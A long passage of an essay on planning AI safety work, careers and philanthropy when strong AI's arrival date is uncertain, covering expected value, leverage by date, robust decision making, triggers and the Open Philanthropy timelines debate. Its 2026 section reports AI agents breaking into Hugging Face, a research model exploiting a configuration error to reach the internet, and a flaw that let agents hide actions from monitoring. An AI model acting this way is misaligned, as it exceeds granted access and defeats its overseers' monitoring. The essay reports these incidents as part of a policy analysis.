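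Another error on his list is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. Take the slow and fast plans from the value-of-information example. The slow plan does 1 unit of good if strong AI comes within 20 years and 10 if it comes later, while the fast plan does 5 and 4. The slow plan can therefore fall short of the better plan by at most 4 units, and the fast plan by at most 6. Someone who only wants to minimise their worst regret will choose the slow plan even if they are 80% sure that strong AI will come within 20 years. But at those odds the slow plan does 2.8 units of good on average, and the fast plan does 4.8.

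### Work that needs a long time

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as now. Ord thinks 2035 could look very different. A market crash could have ruined today's leading AI companies. US export controls on advanced chips could have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment might be above 10%, and the public might support AI laws that seem impossible today. People who warned about AI might also have lost credibility because so many years had passed without the changes they described.

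He concludes from this that planners should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work in today's politics, and less keen on ideas that depend on the details of those politics. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and more careful not to say things that will discredit them if strong AI comes late. They can also spend less time on the daily news about AI.

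Many kinds of work do little good for years and then a lot. Ord's examples include founding a field or an organisation, building a movement, doing basic research or a PhD, making a big career change and rising to a senior post in government. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to effective charities. It has since attracted more than 10,000 people. About ten years ago Ord heard Allan Dafoe describe a field he wanted to found, AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it.

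These are good examples of what patience can achieve, but they all succeeded, and strong AI didn't arrive before they could. Any estimate of what a typical slow project is worth would have to include the many organisations that never grew.

Ord's most useful example is his own decision about whether to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival. He had thought it was too late, but now thinks this was a mistake. A new book would take about five years to have a real effect, including time to find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. It is still worth writing if, without that risk, it would be at least 1.25 times as good as his next best option.

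That penalty is smaller than people tend to imagine when they say there is no time. Ord adds a second one, which is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so each person who works on them directly today may do more good. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for timelines.

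### Dates on which effort does more good

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if strong AI arrives at a given time. It is what *m* stood for in the budget example. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate research and development on AI itself, a narrower achievement than strong AI:

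| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's top US companies | Probably the US, perhaps a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Society | Much as now, with no binding treaty | Used to AI after about a decade | AI deep in the economy for years |
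| AI safety community | Rich, but with no time to spend most of its money | More time to grow and to train people | Twenty more years of learning, but perhaps less influence |

They then separate two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make it less likely that AI systems take control from humanity, or they can improve what happens if AI systems don't. In symbols, if *A* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one,

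impact on takeover = (increase in *A*) × *V*

impact on the rest = *A* × (increase in *V*).

So someone trying to prevent a takeover should care about *V* as well, since preventing a takeover is worth less if the future would probably go badly anyway. Both researchers estimated *V* for each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each assumes that there is no takeover and that the rows above it have gone well:

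| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding war, pandemics and other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and of bargaining between groups | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
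| **All four** | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

(The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16.)

MacAskill thinks a very good future is only about a quarter as likely as Taylor does, but both rate 2035 as the best date for strong AI to arrive. They think faster progress makes a seizure of power more likely if it arrives in 2027. By 2045, China has a better chance of leading, and they think China is more likely to concentrate power. Only the ratio of values between dates matters when choosing which date to focus on. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's published figures, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could lower the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could lower it there by more than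 about 1.3 points by Taylor's figures, or 1.5 by MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policy people who can start at once may well pass that test. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, there will be no time to train newcomers, so each person who is already useful will matter a lot. But nobody could sensibly spend tens of billions of dollars on safety that quickly. By 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and donors might be able to pay for large amounts of research by AI systems that people could still control. So MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to think mainly about dates nearer 2035, and people who can do the work themselves to think about earlier ones. People who want to improve *V*, for instance by preventing coups, should focus on dates around 2045, because *A* is probably higher if there is more time.

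The ratios depend mostly on the rows on values and on reflection, which for both researchers account for about 85% of the difference between 2027 and 2035, measured on a logarithmic scale. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the one on reflection. They also say that estimates made on a different day could easily have ranked 2027 first, and that the idea of tracking *V* matters more than the numbers.

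Planners still have to multiply leverage by probability. On both curves at the start of this section, strong AI is about eight times as likely to arrive between 2028 and 2035 as in 2027. If full automation of AI research followed the same curve, someone would have to lower the risk of a takeover roughly 10 to 12 times as much in the 2027 case as in the later one to justify focusing on 2027. A few people might manage that, but it is much harder than lowering the risk 1.3 or 1.5 times as much.

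### Reasons to favour early dates

The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that if strong AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each of them will matter more. If it takes twenty years, governments and large charities will probably have noticed the problem. Planning for the near future is also easier because we have a fair idea of which companies will build the systems, which methods they will use, and which politicians will be in office, while advice for 2045 has to allow for companies that don't exist yet.

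Another reason to prepare for early dates is that people can switch later. Someone who prepares for 2029 can turn to slower work if nothing has happened by 2030, but someone who prepared for 2045 can't go back and do the urgent work if strong AI comes early. Work for early dates also tends to remain useful if strong AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor agree that a research community that starts with urgent problems can move on to others.

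This argument is strong for research that can begin whenever someone decides to do it, but much weaker for anything that grows over time. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If a movement grows at 25% a year, starting it three years late leaves it about half as big at every later date. Even at 10%, it is about a quarter smaller.

Which dates a plan should prepare for also depends on how dangerous the planner thinks strong AI is. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that there is a 20% chance that strong AI comes early. The optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it comes early and 5% if it comes late. By those figures, 60% of the risk of catastrophe comes from an early arrival. The pessimist might put the same chances at 99% and 80%, in which case nearly 99% of the chance of a good outcome comes from a late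 arrival. Extra work usually changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely, so the optimist has a reason to prepare for early dates and the pessimist for later ones, even though they agree about when strong AI is likely to arrive.

### A career choice

In the newsletter Multiplier, a writer with the username tlevin suggests replacing timelines with a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Some of those decisions, such as how to regulate the companies that build strong AI, may come years before it exists, and others may come well after. He then weights each period by how much a person's work could influence the decisions made in it.

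His example is someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make their later work 40% more useful until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

The crudest method is to treat the median date as a deadline. If the median is the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years that each count for 1.4, so the two options tie at seven.

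A better method counts each year by the chance that strong AI hasn't arrived yet. On the two curves from the start of this section, and up to the end of 2036, that gives:

| | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 9.5 years | 10.6 years |
| Front-loaded curve | 8.8 years | 9.5 years |

The degree wins by about 11% or 9%, so the choice of curve doesn't change the answer.

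Weighting by the importance of decisions gives a similar result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he endorsed putting only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. Up to 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

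Accounting for leverage reverses the ranking. The Multiplier post triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The weights of the four periods, rescaled to total 100, are then 44, 24, 19 and 13. With these weights, the job scores 87 and the degree 61.

That result depends on the multiplier of three, which Tlevin adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey and says could be totally wrong. With Greenblatt's weights, the job is the better choice if the multiplier is above 1.2. The threshold is about 1.5 with the constant hazard rate curve and 1.4 with the front-loaded one.

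So the student will learn more by asking what they could achieve in 2027 and 2028 than by trying to improve their timeline. The multiplier could well be below 1.2 for a junior job with little influence, but it could easily be above three for a job in an office that is drafting an AI law. The example also assumes that people without the degree never get better at their work, which understates the value of taking the job.

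### Saving or spending

Donors have the same choice on a larger scale, since they can give now or invest the money and give more later. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast about early-stage research.

MacAskill suggested that large donors give away only about 5% before the end of 2029, rather than treat AGI as a deadline for spending. He thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, should also expect very high returns from investing in it, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money. Charities now struggle to grow because good staff are scarce, but once AI can do the work, donors could buy as much of it as they want, for example to speed up research on biological defence or on understanding AI systems. Large institutions will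 adapt slowly, so quicker donors may find extraordinary bargains.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for the grant-making organisation Manifund, Carol N (2026) argued for 30% to 50%. Her most interesting objection is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could supply half of their field's money by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait until it has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but $100 billion a year of other donors' money will also have grown tenfold, so their share will fall from half to about 1%.

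The high returns cancel out in this argument because everyone gets them. The share falls because other people's money, which they can't easily spend today, becomes available, so the amount of that money matters. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates the philanthropic assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion and gives 10% as a plausible annual spending rate, or about $40 billion a year. It describes both numbers as highly uncertain.

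Manifund also objects that new organisations need years to work out what to do, learn from mistakes and earn trust, and that donors need practice before they can give away huge amounts well. A commenter on the post added that some other work, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions, also has long lead times. Carol N also thinks that waiting to hand hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems sounds rather like letting AI take over, and would prefer to spend the money while people still have some power.

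Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #181* that donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible to make it go well, because afterwards everyone will be dead, people will have lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of money. He doesn't object to hedging across different futures.

A worked example shows where the date comes in. A dollar spent today does 1 unit of good. Invested at 5% a year after inflation, it becomes $1.63 in ten years. By then other donors have taken the best opportunities, so each dollar does only 0.7 units of good, and the saved dollar does 1.14. (The 0.7 is invented.) If money is useless once strong AI arrives, the donor has to multiply this by the chance that it hasn't:

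1.14 × 0.91 = 1.04 with the constant hazard rate,

1.14 × 0.75 = 0.86 with the front-loaded curve.

Both donors give strong AI a 50% chance by 2100, but on these assumptions one should save and the other should spend because they differ on when it is likely to arrive.

But MacAskill disputes the assumption that money becomes useless. Suppose that if strong AI arrives within the ten years, the invested dollar has grown tenfold and each resulting dollar does *v* units of good. For the donor with the front-loaded curve, saving is then worth

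0.86 + 0.25 × 10 × *v*.

This is more than 1 if *v* is above about 0.06. So if a dollar spent during the intelligence explosion does more than about 6% as much good as a dollar today, this donor should save too, and the two curves lead to the same choice.

In Carol N's example, *v* is far lower. A dollar today is one two-billionth of the year's giving, and later it is about one trillionth, so if the good a dollar does depends only on its share, *v* is about 1/500. With Asterisk's $40 billion a year in place of her $100 billion, *v* is about 1/200, which is still much too low. MacAskill would have to reply that the opportunities grow as well. If the decisions people make during an intelligence explosion matter a hundred times as much as today's, a small share of the money could still do a great deal.

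Carol N suggested in a later comment that MacAskill and Mowshowitz really differ in their priorities. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. He also thinks donors may see more clearly how to do that once the intelligence explosion begins. Mowshowitz, as she reads him, cares more about whether people survive the explosion, and money for that has to be spent beforehand.

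The objection about learning seems the hardest for MacAskill to answer. He raises it himself, worrying that giving money away well may depend on real-world experience that people have to gain one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. He also says that the best use of money today is often whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, later. Carol N replies that this describes much of ordinary giving, since grants made now create the organisations that could use larger grants. If she is right, 5% looks low even for someone who accepts most of MacAskill's case. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

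## Can a plan do without the date?

A plan can do without the date up to a point. Some actions are useful whether strong AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, and planners can put off others until they see signs that they are needed. Planners of water supplies and flood defences have worked this way for about twenty years, because they have to build for the 2060s without knowing how much rain will fall or how high the sea will be.

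An action is robust if it works well across the whole range of plausible dates. A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that sets off a planned response.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners usually start with a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best. Robust decision making, a method from the American research organisation RAND, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

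1. The people who have to decide list their goals, their possible plans and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They compare the plans and either choose one or return to the first step with a better plan.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan against 200 scenarios that varied in climate, import prices and progress on the agency's own projects. The agency counted the plan as a failure wherever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. Nearly all the failures shared three conditions: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and more damage to imported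 supplies than expected. The plan performed reasonably well unless all three occurred together.

RAND then tried versions in which the agency checks every five years whether supply is falling behind demand and takes further measures if the gap is above a set size.

| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| Original plan, fixed for 25 years | Nearly 120 |
| Same first steps, with five-yearly checks | About 30 |
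| Checks, plus more recycling and water storage now | 25 |

The agency chose the last one. Most of the improvement came from the checks, which didn't require a better climate forecast. According to RAND, even customers who doubted climate change could support the result.

The method can also show that a disputed forecast hardly matters. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found, without having to predict the next attack, that the guarantee saved money under nearly any other assumption about Congress.

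Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method is meant to improve decisions, not predictions. But someone still has to choose which futures to test. Suppose a project needs ten years from the end of 2026 to be useful. It fails in 10 of 74 futures if the planner tests it against strong AI arriving in each year from 2027 to 2100, but in 10 of 20 if the planner stops at 2046. Choosing the range has much the same effect as making a forecast, and is easier to overlook.

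### Choosing the moment to act

London's flood planners go further and work out when each decision has to be made. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how. The planners pick something they can measure, such as sea level, and find the value at which the present defences would no longer be enough. They choose a response, estimate its lead time (how long it takes to plan and build), and extend the recent trend to see when the sea will reach that value. Then they count back:

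decision point = expected date of the threshold − lead time − safety margin.

The Thames Barrier is a set of movable gates that close against very high tides. The planners want to keep closures below 70 a year, because more would make the barrier less reliable. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, so at some point they will raise the walls upriver to let more tides through safely. They must decide to do this well before closures reach 70 a year.

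This procedure requires a forecast of only the next few decades, long enough to cover the lead time plus the safety margin, so nobody has to know today how high the sea will be in 2100.

The lead times turned out to be hard to estimate. The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports the first full revision. London needs an upgraded or new barrier by 2070, and the deadline for choosing one has moved from 2050 to 2040 to leave time for planning and approval. The planning time for raising the walls downriver has gone from 5 years to between 10 and 15, while the deadline for the work is still 2040. Even before allowing for construction, planning now has to start between 2025 and 2030, instead of 2035 at the latest.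 The first estimate was too short by a factor of two or three, even though engineers know flood walls very well.

The planners also had time to correct it. The existing barrier protects London to a high standard, and the sea rises slowly enough for a check every five years to be useful.

### Easy to change, or easy to judge

Waiting for evidence can make a technology harder to control. Brundage borrowed this dilemma from Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time people can see a technology's harm, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control is difficult later because people and institutions have adapted to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist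 control.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. He thought people could partly escape the dilemma by keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

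AI is a mixed case by these standards. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, but it will find it much harder to give up data centres it has already paid for, or to withdraw a model that its customers have built their businesses on.

A trigger is one way to handle the dilemma. People make small, reversible preparations while they know little, and leave the large commitments until they know more. This fails if the evidence comes too late for them to make those commitments.

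### AI plans for no particular year

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are very unsure when such AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" safety measures, which developers can put in place quickly if necessary, and concentrate on measures that fit the way companies train AI now. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

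DeepMind's plan gives no median year for the arrival of strong AI, but it depends heavily on a judgement about the next few years. If its researchers had thought strong AI was impossible by 2030, slower, more theoretical approaches would have looked better.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI abilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. That would give researchers a chance to test their safety measures on each new generation of systems and fix what fails. But they don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI takes over much of AI research, several generations could pass in very little time.

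One approach to misuse relies on thresholds. Researchers test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability, and the company adds safeguards if it has. To have the safeguards ready in time, the company would use forecasts of when models will reach each threshold. The plan still includes forecasts, but each is about one ability in the near future rather than strong AI.

RAND applied similar ideas to government policy in its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It asks for strategies that are flexible, adaptive and robust, and recommends some investments at any date, such as technical experts in government and the capacity to test AI systems. Other policies should respond to different kinds of evidence:

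| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety rules | When tests show a dangerous ability, before release |
| Support for research and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts say |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change |

It also gives examples of events that should make planners question a long timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

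The same review warns against treating such events as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean once a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. RAND therefore wants triggers to prompt a reassessment instead. This is more realistic but much weaker, since a government can reassess and do nothing.

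Preparing early isn't automatically robust either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a common argument for it, that being unprepared for strong AI would do far more harm than preparing too soon, could justify almost any precaution. The paper adds that the harms of bad early regulation are easy to miss. Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

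### What happened in 2026

AI companies' safety commitments are the closest thing the field has to working triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for several dangerous abilities, the highest of which is Critical.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new safeguards. In July, the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access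 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

OpenAI acted on preliminary results, which is fairly good evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does. But the break-in had already happened, so it is hard to say how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework once Astra came close to the Critical level. A company can have good reasons to change rules that no longer fit the danger, and OpenAI was also making real sacrifices, including a computing overhead of about 20% for new monitoring. Still, anyone whose plans relied on the old rules had to wait to see what would replace them.

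OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days.

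Here the trigger was an accident, not a capability test. The response worked because it started and finished quickly. Eleven days is enough to repair software, but a response that short is little evidence of whether a company would stop for several years while researchers solved a harder problem.

A trigger also works only if someone notices the event. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

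Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic can argue that stopping alone does little good if a less careful rival is close behind, and a company may be more likely to keep a conditional promise than one that would make it lose its position. But the condition makes the pledge much less useful to everyone else, because anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic would pause must now predict how close its competitors will be, as well as whether its safeguards will be adequate. Collingridge had listed competition among the things that stop people from correcting a technology's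 course.

### When the warning is too short

The main objection to relying on triggers is that they help only if the response is faster than the change they announce. A response is ready in time if

warning time > time to notice the trigger + lead time.

The Environment Agency has years to notice a change in the estuary, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says even yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. It also says that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready by then.

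Planners can get more warning by choosing an earlier trigger, but they need a forecast to know how early. Suppose a government wants a response in place by the time AI does half of all AI research, and the response takes five years to prepare. If AI's share of the research rises by 5 percentage points a year, the government has to start when the share is 25%. If the share doubles every year, it has to start at 1.6%, when hardly anyone will think the matter urgent.

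A longer example shows which estimates are needed. The RAND review says that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislative and administrative work, so suppose that a programme of this kind takes five years and costs $1 billion. If it is ready when strong AI arrives, it prevents $4 billion of harm. The government expects AI to reach the halfway point in research three years before strong AI. (All these figures are invented, in today's money.)

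If the government waits for that trigger, the programme will be two years late whether strong AI comes in 2035 or 2095. The programme is therefore worth running only if it starts without the trigger.

If the programme starts at the end of 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2031. A year's delay would lose protection only against arrival in 2032, and would earn another year's return on the money, say 5% or $50 million. So the programme should start now if the chance of arrival in 2032 is above 1.25% ($50 million divided by $4 billion). The constant hazard rate and the front-loaded curve from the last section both give strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, but only the front-loaded curve puts the chance for 2032 above 1.25%.

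The government could also split the programme. Suppose passing the law and designing the system takes three years and costs $100 million, and hiring staff and setting up the services takes two years and costs the other $900 million. The government could do the first part now and start the second when the trigger occurs. The three-year warning would then be long enough. Putting off the first part by a year would save only $5 million, and the programme would be worth $3.1 billion on arrival, after subtracting the cost of the second part.

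| | Constant hazard rate | Front-loaded curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in 2032 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Whole programme: expected loss from a year's delay | $36 million | $100 million |
| Whole programme: saving from a year's delay | $50 million | $50 million |
| First part only: expected loss from a year's delay | $28 million | $78 million |
| First part only: saving from a year's delay | $5 million | $5 million |

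The two forecasts disagree about whether to start the whole programme now, but they agree about starting the first part. Splitting the work has made the decision robust, at least across these two curves. (The example leaves out upkeep and false alarms, either of which would make the split plan less attractive.)

Neither version helps if strong AI arrives before the end of 2031. The chance of that is about 5% with the constant hazard rate and 12.5% with the front-loaded curve. For someone like Kokotajlo, whose median is 2030, it is above 50%. People with such short timelines need measures they can apply in weeks or months, as DeepMind's researchers concluded.

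The split plan also depends on the three-year warning. If strong AI arrived 18 months after the trigger, the second part would finish six months late, and the government would again have to choose between paying for everything in advance and going without. So the government needs to estimate how fast AI would improve once it was doing half of the research, a question close to one that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil could not agree on.

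## What has the debate over dates done so far?

At least two organisations have said that their views about when strong AI might arrive changed their plans. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, partly because its leaders thought transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, moved most of its new work to AGI in 2025. Both acted on a rough view that strong AI might come fairly soon, and it is much harder to find a plan that changed because of a detailed model of the date. Most of the harm that people blame on the debate is just as hard to trace.

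### Open Philanthropy's 10%

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's areas, but a lower priority. He wrote this at the time of the decision, so it is better evidence of how the forecast affected that decision than later recollections would be.

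Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys and trend lines. He based his forecast mostly on long discussions with three fairly junior researchers who were also his friends, one of them Dario Amodei, and admitted that he couldn't expect these to convince outsiders. The foundation's timeline reports later set out the reasoning in a form that critics could check.

Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson described earlier. It also lists Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, and Davidson's study of how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The foundation says it has no institutional view on AI, and Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) gave this as a reason not to post its key graphs on social media.

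Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority four years before Cotra's report, so the report can't have caused that decision, though it could have affected later ones. Cotra led the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. But nobody has published evidence that her forecast determined where the money went.

### Did long estimates mislead the foundation?

Yudkowsky (2025) believes that the estimates made Open Philanthropy's grants worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that as late as 2020 the foundation's position centred on Cotra's median of 2050 and on Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for an AI catastrophe. He said its staff had told him in person to expect funding decisions based on roughly these views.

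He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He did not count conceding a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship interrupting the evacuation to announce a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

In one reply, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that a median forecast of strong AI in 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. People almost always prefer to prepare for strong AI arriving early, because they think extra effort achieves more then.

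Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, went further. It seemed to him that most of the foundation's AI safety money was aimed at cases where AI arrived within 30 years and was more dangerous than the 10% figure would imply. He thought its staff would have run a very different programme if they had done what was best for AI more than 30 years away.

We can't tell what a funder was preparing for from its median year alone, because a long median is compatible with a programme aimed at early arrival. By the budget formula in the section on planning, a funder whose median is 30 years away should devote most of its money to arrival within those 30 years if it thinks its work matters even slightly more in that case. To justify spending half the budget on the 10% chance of arrival by 2036, the work would have to matter nine times as much in that case.

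Karnofsky also replied, accepting that his forecasts might count as bad. In 2021 he gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and he now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. But he denied that a poor forecast proves a poor decision. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought the foundation would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines, many of whom wanted less work on policy and grants made as fast as possible.

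Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and argued that a funder who says the danger is probably distant but pays for some papers just in case tends to get papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know what the funder wants to hear. The researcher from the funded centre remembered the opposite problem. Someone at Open Philanthropy had refused to share their opinion on a question so that grantees wouldn't adjust their own to match.

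Yudkowsky's critics also pointed to Davidson's report on the speed of automation, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. Someone who worked on the model said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, which suggests that the organisation wasn't just reacting to the change in mood after ChatGPT, even though the report came out only two months after ChatGPT's release.

Nobody in the exchange listed the grants by the dates they were based on. Most of the evidence came from people's memories, and some of those people had run the programme or benefited from it. The individual grants they mentioned don't settle much either. One commenter noted that long timelines, short timelines or Sam Altman's persuasiveness could each explain why the foundation gave money to OpenAI in 2017. Another said the foundation had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and had chosen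 the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. That sounds more like worry about MIRI's reputation than a judgement about dates.

Yudkowsky had made the same charge against effective altruists in Oxford, that they expected AGI only after 30 years or more, and in this case there were records. Replying to his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord gave the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their timelines for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, which was then 17 years away. Eight people aren't the whole of Oxford, but the charge looks wrong for most of this group.

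Cotra's report, which had a median of 2050, may also have helped to produce one of the best-known forecasts of early arrival, Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo says he went through her spreadsheet, changed the inputs to ones he found more plausible, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing the inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo granted that intuition plays a central part, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Another commenter thought he was giving Cotra far too much credit.

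### What the year in *AI 2027* meant

The forecast *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. In the launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland said their team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would be close enough to reality to help people prepare. According to the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

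The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, treated 2027 on its website as roughly the most likely single year for strong AI to arrive. The most likely year can still have a low probability, which the scenario's title doesn't convey. In January 2026 the group published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

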